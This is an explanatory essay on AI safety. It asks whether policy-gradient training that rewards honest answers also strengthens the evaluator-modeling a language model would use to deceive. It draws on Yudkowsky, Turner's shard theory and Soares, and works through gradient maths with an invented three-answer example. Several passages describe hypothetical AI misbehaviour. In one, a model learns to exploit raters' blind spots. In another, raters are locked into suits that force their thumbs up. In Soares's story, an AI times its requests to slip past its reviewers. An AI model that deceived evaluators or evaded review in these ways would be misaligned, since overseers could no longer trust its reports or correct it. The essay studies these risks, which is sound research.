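# Does rewarding honest answers also strengthen the machinery of deception? Shared evaluator-modeling in trained AI systems

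## How reward shapes a network, and why shared parts matter for deception

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of human writing. Then they give it questions and tasks, score its output, and adjust the weights again to make the kinds of output that scored well more common. The score can come from a person, an automatic test, or a reward model, which is a separate network that imitates human ratings. "Evaluator" here means any of these.

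An evaluator who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one will reward both. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters for honesty. Some expect training on ratings to make models deceptive. Others reply that training strengthens only what a model does, so a model that nearly always answers honestly gets almost no practice in deceiving. One objection to this reply is that explaining a true answer well requires predicting what the evaluator knows and what will convince them, and a deceiver would need the same prediction. If one part of the network makes that prediction in both cases, each reward for an honest answer may also strengthen something that deception could use.

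### From pretraining to policy gradients

Suppose a billing program dates every invoice one month early because its date function counts January as month zero. A model changes one line and writes a short explanation for a reviewer. The reviewer reads both and gives a score without running the program.

A good explanation depends on guessing what she knows and what she might want to know. She may not know that the function counts from zero, so the explanation should mention it. She will probably wonder whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the program, so it helps to report a search for other cases. Evaluator-modeling means representing what an evaluator knows, believes, checks and approves of, and shaping an answer to fit.

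Much of this ability develops before any rating. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an example in 2026 from a base model, which has only been pretrained. The example is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue such a story sensibly, the network has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. A model that can do this for fictional characters already has the means to do something similar for a reviewer before its first rated task.

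Reinforcement learning is training by scores, and policy gradients are a common family of rules for doing it. Suppose the model writes four explanations of the same repair, and the reviewer scores them 9, 6, 5 and 4. Each explanation's advantage is its score minus the expected score. Using the average, 6, as the expected score gives advantages of +3, 0, −1 and −2. For every weight in the network, the rule calculates whether a small increase would make each explanation more or less probable. It then adjusts the weights to make the explanation that scored 9 more probable and the one that scored 4 less probable, with larger adjustments for advantages further from zero.

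Some versions replace the average with a critic, a second network that estimates how good a situation is. As *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* explains, training then strengthens an action when the critic rates the resulting situation higher than the previous one. If the critic's ratings are wrong, training can therefore strengthen actions that never earn reward.

The reviewer gives the whole answer a 9 without marking which sentence earned it or which part of the network produced that sentence. Deciding what to strengthen after a reward is called the credit assignment problem. Policy gradients solve it crudely, by adjusting every weight that influenced the wording.

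Researchers who look inside networks search for circuits, groups of connected weights that together do one job. They usually test for a circuit by intervening on the network. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* explains that if researchers delete a circuit and the model no longer knows some fact, they conclude that the circuit carried that fact. To show that a component is shared, they would have to find that disabling it worsens both the model's honest explanations and its deceptive ones.

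Deception needs a narrower definition than "wrong answer". If the model misreads the code and tells the reviewer that a useless change works, it has made a mistake. It deceives her when it represents the change as useless and writes something that serves to make her believe it works. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes an account on which a model trained to always say that the sky is green is not strategically deceptive either, because its output does not depend on anything it represents about other people's beliefs.

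A model's capacity for deception is how well it would deceive, and its disposition is how often it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a repair has failed, the model writes a misleading explanation 1% of the time, and the reviewer believes 20% of those explanations. She is then deceived in 0.2% of the cases where the repair failed. If training triples the capacity, so that she believes 60%, and leaves the disposition unchanged, the figure rises to 0.6%. But if the same training also cuts the disposition to a fifth, the figure falls to 0.12%, lower than at the start. Evidence that honest training increases the capacity for deception is therefore not enough to show that it leads to more deception, because the effect also depends on how the training changes the disposition.

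### Ratings that teach their own errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) makes the pessimistic case about human feedback in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings accurately must also learn to predict these errors.

Our reviewer might give higher marks to explanations that mention a passing test, whether or not the test touches the bug, and lower marks to explanations that admit doubt. A network that represented these habits would predict her scores in such cases better than one that tracked only whether repairs work. The pressure to predict ratings therefore favors a model of the reviewer that includes how she can be fooled. There is also an incentive to use that model for deception, because deceiving the people who assign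 a reward is another way to get a high reward (point 18 of the list).

In point 20, Yudkowsky describes what a good predictor of ratings contains and what would follow if something maximized the ratings. He does not establish that a trained model would maximize them, and in point 16 of the same list he denies that training a model on a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) makes that function the model's goal.

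The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses this gap. Eli, who is rereading Yudkowsky's list, cannot see why somewhat skewed ratings should be fatal. His respondent thinks "bias" is the wrong word because it suggests ratings that are nearly right, when human judgements can be far off. Someone may spend 95% of a day at a theme park standing in line, but the lines may make up perhaps 30% of the memory, and a rating given that evening will reflect the memory. The respondent accepts an approximate measure as long as it is approximately right everywhere. The problem arises when the measure is completely wrong in some places and something is searching for high scores there. For example, a reviewer's marks may track correctness quite well for ordinary explanations but very badly for explanations selected to impress her.

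Eli describes the mechanism most important for deception. When people rate a model's own output, they penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. Rewarding an accidental misstatement makes it more likely to recur, and over many rounds this could turn accidents into sophisticated misrepresentation. He considers training a reward model on people's ratings of a fixed set of descriptions, but quickly drops the idea because the model in training would learn to game the reward model as it would have gamed the people.

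Yet he does not think this settles the matter, because most of what raters reward is also good. Feedback reinforces both doing what looks good and doing what is good, so the model should end up with some motivation to do what is good. The respondent answers that the two differ at some points in training, and that a model that pursues ratings scores higher at those points, so a long enough run favours models that pursue ratings.

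That answer depends on how often the two differ and on what the model has learned by then. Eli thinks that simple aversions, such as one to hurting people, are easier to learn than a detailed picture of the rating process, and that the model may learn them first. The respondent replies with a scenario in which developers test a model in a simulation where it could lock simulated raters into suits that force their thumbs up. The model accurately understands its own training, predicts that the real raters watching the simulation would mark this down, and declines. The reward for refusing strengthens the reasoning behind the refusal, including the step of predicting what the real raters will think. Outside the simulation, where the model could lock the real raters into the suits, the same step would give it a reason to do so.

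In this scenario, the model behaves well throughout training, and no lie needs to be rewarded. Its good behaviour strengthens its prediction of evaluators, so the scenario anticipates the objection from shared parts. But it assumes a model that already chooses its actions by their predicted ratings, which is most of what a sceptic would want shown. The respondent defends this assumption by arguing that a general intelligence works mainly by modeling the world and searching for plans, and relies little on fixed habits. Eli remains only partly persuaded and says GPT-4 looks to him more like a pile of overlapping habits, but neither of them has experimental evidence.

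They do agree that better-informed raters would shrink the problem. If raters knew everything, high ratings and good outcomes would coincide during training, and misrepresentation would earn no reward. A reviewer who ran the billing program would at least remove the reward for claiming that a broken repair works. The respondent adds that even with perfect raters, the model could end up pursuing either good outcomes or good ratings, because both would earn the same reward during training.

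### The credit-assignment reply

Other researchers think arguments of this kind are wrong to start by asking what would score highest. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, asks how a reward changes the network when it arrives. He denies that reinforcement learning by default produces what he calls reward optimizers, agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

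Turner's main example is a robot that learns to put trash in a bin. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that triggers an update. At those moments the network is processing trash, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens the routines that do this. The robot may later represent the fact that the button causes updates. Turner sees no reason why it should then go for the button, because no update has ever strengthened that behavior.

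He also responds to the objection that some theorems prove reinforcement learning converges to the best possible policy. Those theorems assume that the agent explores enough to find the high-reward options. An agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself, and real systems do not explore that way. In notes added later, he limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a separate model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

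The essay's reasoning about reward-seeking also applies to deception, though the essay makes no claim about how well a model could lie. Suppose the model explains ten thousand repairs and misleads the reviewer in five of them, and she catches three. The updates make explanations like the three she caught less probable and explanations like the two she missed more probable. The other 9,995 episodes contain no deception to strengthen. On this view, deception stays weak because the model rarely deceives and is seldom rewarded when it does. This seems to answer the simple argument that training will find a successful lie because it would score well, since a policy gradient learns only from explanations the model actually wrote.

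Shard theory, a research programme to which Turner contributed, gives a more detailed account of what an update strengthens. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which reward built it up. The overview *Shard Theory* illustrates this with a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The brain's built-in reward circuitry cannot identify which computations were responsible, so it strengthens, roughly, whatever has been active over the past half minute, including both the useful routine of reaching for a red disk and random twitches. The overview calls the strengthening of the twitches "splash damage". The twitches do not last, because they lead to reward no more reliably than anything else, while the reaching routine is repeatedly active when sugar arrives and so continues to strengthen.

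Shard theory is a conjecture, and its proponents present it as one. *Shard Theory* admits that its attempt will probably not succeed. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* complains that, for plain policy-gradient training, the definition of a shard is so broad that it is hard to get surprising and testable predictions from it. Turner has also revised the principle behind the theory. His essay originally said that reward in policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he noted that this is not true in general, and rewrote the passage to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The corrected statement describes behaviour and leaves open which internal parts an update changes, which is the central question in the dispute about deception.

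The scope of Turner's arguments is also disputed. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* finds them sensible for training like ChatGPT's, where a model first imitates people and then receives ratings on single outputs, but much less convincing for systems that learn in a more open-ended way.

Turner has since revised one of his arguments. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward at all, any more than a robot working in a blue room would think about making the walls blue. If thoughts about reward come late, other habits will already control the agent's behaviour. He noted in *Reward is not the optimization target* that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways he had not analysed. By 2025 he considered this a serious omission. Language models already have concepts such as reward when reinforcement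 learning begins, so they can think about reward in the first episode, and training on human ratings may well reinforce that thought. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may have picked up the idea from their training text that clever AIs seek reward.

He still holds the main thesis, predicting that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone aims for that result. He says he would be proved wrong by a model that, after standard training, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings and also tries to influence the reward itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns it.

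His concession is about the concept of reward, but the same reasoning applies more easily to people. A network that can track what Linda and David believe does not have to learn late in training that reviewers have beliefs. Whatever it uses to represent those beliefs can be active from the first rated explanation.

### The objection from shared parts

The credit-assignment reply counts episodes. It asks in how many of them the model deceived someone, finds few, and concludes that deception got little reinforcement. One can also count parts. In each of the 9,995 honest episodes the model had to work out what the reviewer did not know and what would satisfy her, and in most of them the result earned a reward. Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

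1. Honest, helpful answers use evaluator-modeling.
2. Deceptive answers, if the model gave them, would use the same parts of the network for it.
3. Reward for the honest answers strengthens those parts.
4. Stronger parts would make deception more convincing, or more likely.

If all four hold, rewarding honest answers adds something to deception even when the model never deceives anyone in training.

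The objection does not refute the principle of credit assignment. Suppose, despite Turner's correction, that reward reinforces only computations that fired. The computation that predicts the reviewer fired in every honest episode, so the principle implies that it should grow stronger. The objection instead challenges the inference from "the model did not deceive" to "deception gained nothing". That inference assumes that the parts a deceptive answer would use are inactive while the model is being honest. Neither Turner nor shard theory supplies this assumption. *Shard Theory* allows for the opposite. Shards are subcircuits of one network, and they may share the detectors that track the current situation or have separate ones. If they share all of them, every shard uses the same model of the world.

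The premise that honest answers use evaluator-modeling is easy to believe for the billing explanation, but harder to believe for every honest answer. For example, "Changed one line, months now count from one" is true and takes hardly any thought about the reader. How much evaluator-modeling an honest answer contains will depend on how much the ratings reward explanations that fit the reader.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives some support to the premise that honesty and deception share parts. It lists abilities that a strategic deceiver would probably need: a model of the world, including what other agents think and how they will react; a model of itself; a model of the user's state; the pursuit of goals over long periods; and reasoning that it can keep hidden. Most of these have honest uses. For example, language models can already infer a user's age, education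 and preferences from text, which is useful for both tutoring and fraud. But a network can use different machinery for the same ability in different situations. The paper raises the possibility that a network stores a single fact in three slightly different ways and uses one or another depending on how someone phrases the question. A network might likewise use one mechanism to predict the reviewer when it explains and another when it misleads, in which case rewarding honest answers would not strengthen the mechanism it uses to mislead.

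Testing whether honesty and deception share parts of a network requires examples of a model doing each. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. An experimenter who mislabels honest mistakes as lies may conclude that honesty and deception share a part that is only involved in being wrong.

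Shard theory's account of the twitches supports the objection that reward strengthens the shared parts. According to the theory, a twitch fades because it has no steady connection with reward. Correctly predicting what will satisfy the reviewer is very steadily connected with reward, so by the same reasoning that ability should grow stronger. But pretraining may have already made the ability so good that ratings add little to it and mostly change when the model uses it.

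The last premise combines a claim about capacity with a claim about disposition, and the two need different evidence. The respondent in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes a related distinction between concepts a model thinks with and concepts its planning aims at. A model can represent a reviewer's blind spots in great detail because that helps it avoid misunderstandings, but something more is needed for its plans to target them.

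Nate Soares (2023) makes a similar objection in *Deep Deceptiveness*, where he argues against the hope that developers can simply train deception out. He imagines an AI that designs experiments for a human-run biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads toward deceiving them. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. The delays occur because staff stop to review the lists, but the AI cannot think about that directly, because thinking about review is too close to thinking about evading it. So it translates the problem into an abstract graph, a technique that has worked well for it in strategy games and network routing. Some nodes represent the operators, and numbers on the connections represent how carefully each one checks. By searching the graph, the AI finds that it should send the request on a certain weekday, after a dozen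 or so smaller ones. It has found a way past its reviewers using only techniques it developed on harmless work.

Soares offers the story as an illustration, not evidence, and calls it unlikely and overly specific. He claims more generally that a model can slowly develop a habit of thought over many honest problems, then apply it, fully formed, to a case where the result is deception. He thinks developers cannot prevent this by penalizing the habits themselves without crippling the model. His argument is close to the third and fourth premises, but it concerns problem-solving techniques instead of evaluator-modeling. This difference affects how far his argument applies here, because translating a problem into a graph has no special connection with deceiving people, and his story needs several such techniques to combine in a way nobody foresaw. Predicting what the reviewer will believe is much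 closer to deceiving her. If a repair had failed, a model that could make this prediction would need little more than a preference for the explanation she will accept over the true one to deceive her.

Rewards for honest explanations also affect that preference. When the repair works, the true explanation is also the acceptable one, so the reward does not favour honesty over acceptability. When the repair fails and the reviewer rewards the model for saying so, the update favours reporting the failure over hiding it. This second kind of episode may train the model to predict the reviewer just as much as the first, while making it less inclined to use those predictions to deceive her.

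## How rewarding an honest answer changes the chance and quality of a deceptive one

Rewarding an honest explanation strengthens the model's prediction of the reviewer and also shifts the model toward honesty. The policy-gradient rule determines the size of each effect, and one can calculate both, at least for a model small enough to write out in full.

### The update after one rewarded answer

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to a particular prompt, and r(y) for the score that answer would receive. The model's average score is the sum of π(y) r(y) over every answer it could give. To raise the average, training needs its gradient, written ∇. This is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the average rises as that weight rises. The scores do not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

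∇(average score) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of the natural logarithm of π(y) is the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y). The rewritten sum weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so developers can estimate the sum by sampling answers from the model and averaging r(y) ∇log π(y) over them. They never need the score of an answer the model did not write, and the credit-assignment reply relies on this property.

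They can also replace r(y) with the advantage, A, which subtracts the same expected score from every answer. This does not change the update on average, because the probabilities always sum to one and Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) is therefore zero. A single answer y then changes the weights, θ, by

Δθ = η A ∇log π(y)

where η is the step size, a small number that the developers choose.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of this rule, for training on mathematical problems. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes it, GRPO has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The reviewer's scores of 9, 6, 5 and 4 would give advantages of about +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. GRPO typically applies the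 same advantage to every word of an answer, including words that reflect guesses about the reader.

The appendix to *DeepSeekMath* expresses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy supplied answers, in the same form. The only differences are where the answers come from and the number that multiplies the gradient, which is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning. Experiments on supervised fine-tuning are therefore informative about rewards too, although a supplied answer may be one the model would hardly ever have written.

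### From the honest answer to the deceptive one

Let h be the honest answer that earned the reward and d a deceptive answer that the model could have given to the same prompt. The reward moves the weights by Δθ, and this moves log π(d) by approximately ∇log π(d) · Δθ. Substituting the update gives

Δlog π(d) ≈ η A (∇log π(h) · ∇log π(d))

The dot between the gradients means multiplying their values for each weight and adding the results. If log π(d) rises by 0.05, the deceptive answer becomes about 5% more frequent, for example rising from 1% of answers to 1.05%.

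Suppose a network had only three weights, u, v and w. Raising u makes both the honest answer h and the deceptive answer d more probable, with gradients of 2 and 1, so u contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Raising v affects only h, with a gradient of 3, so v contributes 3 × 0 = 0. Raising w makes h more probable and d less probable, with gradients of 1 and −1, so w contributes 1 × (−1) = −1. The total is +1, so rewarding the honest answer would make the deceptive answer more probable even though the model never gave it, and the whole increase would come through u.

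The formula is an approximation. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact error, which grows with the square of the step size and with how sharply log π(d) curves in the direction of the step. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning on language models and treats the error as negligible in practice, because developers use small step sizes and often cap the gradient's size. This applies to a single step, but a long run consists of many steps with changing gradients.

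Tomihari's formula contains the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table of dot products between the gradients of the network's raw outputs. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) treats such products as a measure of how similar two inputs are to the network. If two inputs are very different by this measure, changing the network's output on one has little effect on its output on the other. Two explanations that look alike to a reader could still have gradients with a dot product near zero if the network used different weights to produce them.

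*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that one-step influence is symmetric up to the same small error. If rewarding h raises log π(d) by some amount, rewarding d equally would raise log π(h) by that amount, and penalizing d would lower it. So a reviewer who penalizes a deception may also weaken the honest explanations that share parts with it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar effect for GRPO: when incorrect answers resemble correct ones inside the network, penalizing the incorrect answers slows the growth in the correct answers' likelihood and can even reverse it.

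### What the dot product measures in practice

Honest and deceptive answers share some features that have nothing to do with modeling the evaluator. For example, both might begin "The date function counts January as month zero, so I changed one line." The honest answer continues "I did not look for the same mistake elsewhere", while the deceptive one continues "I found no other cases." Rewarding the honest answer also makes the shared opening more probable.

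Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, observed this with wrong answers to math problems. They collected about 4,000 incorrect solutions from the language model Qwen3-8B, had a stronger model correct each one with as few edits as possible, and trained Qwen3-8B on only the corrected solutions. The probability of the incorrect solutions also rose. Lin and Han explain this by splitting each solution's gradient into a part for the shared opening and a part for the ending. The part for the opening is identical in both, so training on the correct solution also makes the opening of the incorrect one more likely. They conclude that training also needs negative examples to separate the two endings.

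A positive dot product therefore does not establish that two answers share a component for predicting the evaluator. Tomihari found that even unrelated texts have similar representations inside a network. The final internal representations of different prompts and answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language model Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A dot product near zero does not rule out a shared component either, because the positive contributions of weights like u can cancel the negative ones of weights like w.

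Researchers also disagree about how much the gradients of good and bad answers overlap. *TraPO* (2025), which analyses how GRPO on one question affects answers to another, assumes that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers are nearly at right angles in large networks, so their dot product is close to zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states that the dot product is frequently positive for a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, because the two share the prompt and the network's representations of words. A rejected answer can then become more probable even though training directly penalizes it. Both positions could hold if gradients overlap strongly for answers to the same prompt and weakly for answers to different prompts, but *TraPO* only assumes the weak overlap.

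There is some evidence that gradients can connect quite different prompts. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examined models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. It tested whether gradient similarity to the models' harmful answers on questions unrelated to coding could pick out the insecure code among the training examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the link was strong in a Mistral model (0.865) but weak in a Qwen model (0.604). It connected one kind of bad output to another, so the result doesn't establish whether real networks share parts between honest outputs and deceptive ones.

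### An example with three answers

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about any real network. Suppose the model can respond to the reviewer in three ways:

- a tailored honest explanation, which fits what she knows and is likely to ask;
- a tailored deceptive explanation, which fits her equally well but reports a search for similar mistakes that the model never made;
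- an untailored answer, such as "Changed one line."

A network gives each option a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. (A real language model chooses word by word, while the example treats the whole answer as a single choice.) Let the logits be

- tailored honest: a_h + s
- tailored deceptive: a_d + s
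- untailored: a_o

There are only four weights. One, s, is the strength of evaluator-modeling, which both tailored answers use. Each of the other three belongs to a single answer.

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives how GRPO changes logits. A reward raises the chosen option's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other option's logit in proportion to that option's own probability. If ε is the step size times the advantage, rewarding the tailored honest answer raises a_h by ε(1 − π_h) and lowers a_d by επ_d and a_o by επ_o. Because s appears in both tailored logits, it receives the sum of their changes, ε(1 − π_h − π_d), which equals επ_o. Evaluator-modeling therefore grows in proportion to how often the model still gives untailored answers.

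Adding up the consequences for the deceptive answer gives

Δlog π_d = ε(π_o² − π_h − π_d + Σπ²)

where Σπ² is the sum of the three squared probabilities. The separate π_o² comes through s, because s rises by επ_o and each unit of s raises log π_d by π_o. Everything else comes through the numbers that belong to single answers. The table gives the result for two stages of training, in units of ε and with rounding.

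| Effect of rewarding the tailored honest answer once | Honest 20%, deceptive 1%, untailored 79% | Honest 90%, deceptive 1%, untailored 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in s | +0.79 | +0.09 |
| Change in log π_d through s | +0.62 | +0.01 |
| Change in log π_d through the other weights | +0.45 | −0.09 |
| Total change in log π_d | +1.08 | −0.08 |
| Change in the log-odds of deception against honesty | −0.81 | −0.11 |

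With ε at 0.1 and untailored answers starting at 79%, one update raises the probability of the deceptive answer from 1% to about 1.1% and that of the tailored honest answer from 20% to about 24%. The reviewer therefore sees more deception, but the ratio of tailored honest answers to deceptive ones also rises, from 20 to almost 22. This ratio rises because the reward raises a_h and slightly lowers a_d. The shared strength s cannot affect it because s adds the same amount to both logits.

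The 0.45ε that does not come through s is partly an artefact of treating "untailored" as one answer. The update sharply lowers that answer's logit, and the deceptive answer gains some of the probability it loses. Real models can give an untailored answer in a great many ways. If the 79% were spread thinly over thousands of them, each with its own logit, the contribution of the other weights would change from +0.45ε to −0.17ε, while the contribution through s would stay at 0.62ε. The deceptive answer would then still become more frequent, but only because of the shared part.

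Experiments on supervised fine-tuning show a comparable pattern. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) developed a framework for tracing how learning one answer changes the probability of others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on this framework, describes training small language models on 5,000 preferred answers and tracking the probability of other responses to 500 of the same prompts. Rephrasings of the preferred answers became more probable at first, then less. Scrambled, ungrammatical responses became less probable from the start. The thesis attributes this to two effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar responses, but it also lowers the probability of other responses because all responses share a fixed total. As the model becomes confident in the trained answer, the first effect weakens and the second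 outweighs it. The experiments did not involve deception, but one would expect a deceptive answer to behave like the rephrasings if it is similar enough to a rewarded honest one.

### Why the effect fades during training

The right-hand column of the table shows saturation. When only 9% of answers are untailored, a reward adds 0.09ε to s, about a ninth of what it adds when 79% are. Changes in s also have little effect on how often the model deceives. Nearly every answer already uses evaluator-modeling, so when one tailored answer becomes more likely, it mostly displaces other tailored answers.

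Repeating the update in many small steps, starting with 79% untailored answers, shows the whole course. The deceptive answer starts at 1% and peaks at about 1.6%, when untailored answers have fallen to roughly 36%. It is back to 1.2% when they reach 9%, and drops below 1% once they fall under about 6%. Removing s from both logits and repeating the calculation gives a peak of 1.2%, so sharing s adds about 0.4 percentage points at the peak but does not prevent the later decline. Meanwhile, the ratio of tailored honest to deceptive answers improves from 20 to 1 to about 75 to 1.

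Tomihari's experiments suggest that real training moves toward this kind of saturation. He trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO and measured the entropy of the first word of its answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. Entropy fell steadily during training. In separate runs, it ended lower with high-reward data (1.5) than with low-reward data (2.4). A model that concentrates on high-scoring answers has fewer alternatives left for rewards to displace. Untailored answers become rare in this way only if tailored ones score better, and they might not with a reviewer who likes short notes.

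In the example, s affects only how often the model gives each answer, so showing an effect on the quality of deception takes one more assumption. Suppose the model can also tell a crude lie that doesn't use s, and that it gives the crude and the tailored lie 1% of the time each and the untailored honest answer 78% of the time. Rewarding the tailored honest answer once then raises the log-odds of the tailored lie against the crude one by 0.79ε. When the model deceives, it therefore tells the lie that fits the reviewer more often. This change in the mix of deceptive answers raises capacity without the model having to learn a new way to deceive. The effect also fades as answers that don't use s disappear.

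An honest answer can become more likely relative to a deceptive one without deception becoming less likely, and a similar gap between relative and absolute change can be large in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "No" more likely relative to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In a larger experiment, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This happened because the preferred and rejected answers were too similar inside the network, and removing the most similar pairs from the data largely fixed the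 problem. The mechanism differs from the three-answer example because it depends on pushing down a rejected answer, but the results show that developers who track only the margin between a good and a bad answer can miss a rise in a different bad one.

### A situation that training never reached

So far we have compared the honest and deceptive answers in the situation where the model is rewarded. Now suppose that, after training, the model writes to a manager about a failed repair to a payroll program. It has the same three kinds of answer, but their logits are a_h′ + s, a_d′ + s and a_o′. The only weight the two situations share is s.

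*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on making models refuse fewer harmless requests, uses the general formula for this case. Training on one prompt changes the answers to another through the kernel that connects the two prompts. Here the connection is s alone. A reward in the billing case raises s by επ_o, and the deceptive answer in the payroll case changes by

Δlog π_d′ = ε π_o π_o′

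where π_o′ is the probability of an untailored answer to the manager. If this is 0.50 and the figure for the billing case is 0.79, log π_d′ rises by 0.40ε. The honest answer to the manager gains exactly as much, so the odds between the two stay where they were. No weight that separates honesty from deception in the payroll case has moved.

Over a whole run, deception can change differently in the two situations. In the run described above, s rises by about 1.2 by the time untailored answers in the billing case are down to 9%. Suppose the payroll case began with 45% honest, 5% deceptive and 50% untailored answers. The same rise in s would increase deception there to 7.7%, and it would stay at that level because nothing in the payroll case pushes it back down. However large s became, deception could not exceed 10%, because there are always nine honest tailored answers for each deceptive one.

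This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only s carries over. Rewards in the billing case also raise a_h, the preference for the honest answer, and something like that preference may carry over too. If the changes in a_h and a_d applied in full to the payroll case, deception there would fall from 5% to 2.6%. If only half of each change applied, it would fall to 4.6%. Shared evaluator-modeling makes deception more frequent in a new situation only when it carries over considerably better than the preference for honesty.

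This could plausibly happen because predicting a reader is useful in almost any task, while rewarding a model for admitting that it did not search for other bugs might teach it only to make that admission. But training that rewards honesty across many kinds of task would encourage the model to learn a general preference for honesty, and the mathematics does not favour either outcome.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports a result that resembles the payroll case. The experiment tracked the probability of answering one training question with the answer to a different training question. The probability of these mismatched answers rose throughout training, although one would expect it to fall. The probability of the rephrasings, by contrast, rose and then fell. The thesis suggests that this may explain some false statements by language models, such as a call to a function "fscore" that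 does not exist in a software library but appears in loose online discussion of it. Each answer became more probable through training on its own question as well as on similar ones, so the experiment does not isolate influence between situations. It does show that probability can build up where training never marked anything as wrong.

### What the example leaves out

The two tailored answers may rely on s to different degrees. A short honest report may use very little evaluator-modeling, whereas a lie has to pass whatever checks the reviewer makes. Let the deceptive logit be a_d + cs, where c measures how strongly deception relies on the shared part. With the original probabilities of 20%, 1% and 79%, the odds still move toward honesty when c is 2, but only by 0.03ε, compared with 0.81ε when c is 1. When c is 3, they move toward deception by 0.73ε. In the payroll case, the odds move toward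 deception if c is above 1 and toward honesty if it is below 1. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on c, which no one has measured in a real model.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Tomihari's formulation, each answer's reward is reduced by a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. This limits how far s can grow. Lin and Han calculate that, under a related training objective, the multiplier on the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.000045 once the model's preference for an answer has grown far enough beyond the reference copy's. Such a penalty is calculated only on answers to the training prompts. It limits changes in the payroll case only through the weights that case shares with training, and it does not measure any rise in deception there.

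A penalty also affects how well the formula holds. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained ones makes training equivalent to learning with a neural tangent kernel. The one-step calculation should then remain useful for longer.

The example also assumes plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory*, the formula still holds with this scaling placed between the two gradients. A weight with small but consistent gradients can then move almost as fast as one with large gradients. As untailored answers become rare, the gradient on s shrinks but keeps the same direction, so Adam could keep s growing for longer than the example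 implies.

Finally, a real network has many layers, and the dot products change as it learns. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a fixed kernel could describe fine-tuning on 14 language tasks, and found that it often could when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland checked a looser condition for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. Both results concern fine-tuning, and long reinforcement-learning runs may move the weights much further.

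Turner conjectures in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that updates build more easily on abstractions a network already has. For example, someone who already flees from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to flee from large furry animals. He cites the suggestion that the neural tangent kernel adapts during training, which helps a network learn faster along dimensions similar to those it has already learned. If that is right, an evaluator-model from pretraining would receive a larger share of each update than a new component would. The preference for honesty might benefit in the same way, because pretraining text also contains a great deal about honest and dishonest people.

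## Whether the same internal parts model evaluators for honest and deceptive answers

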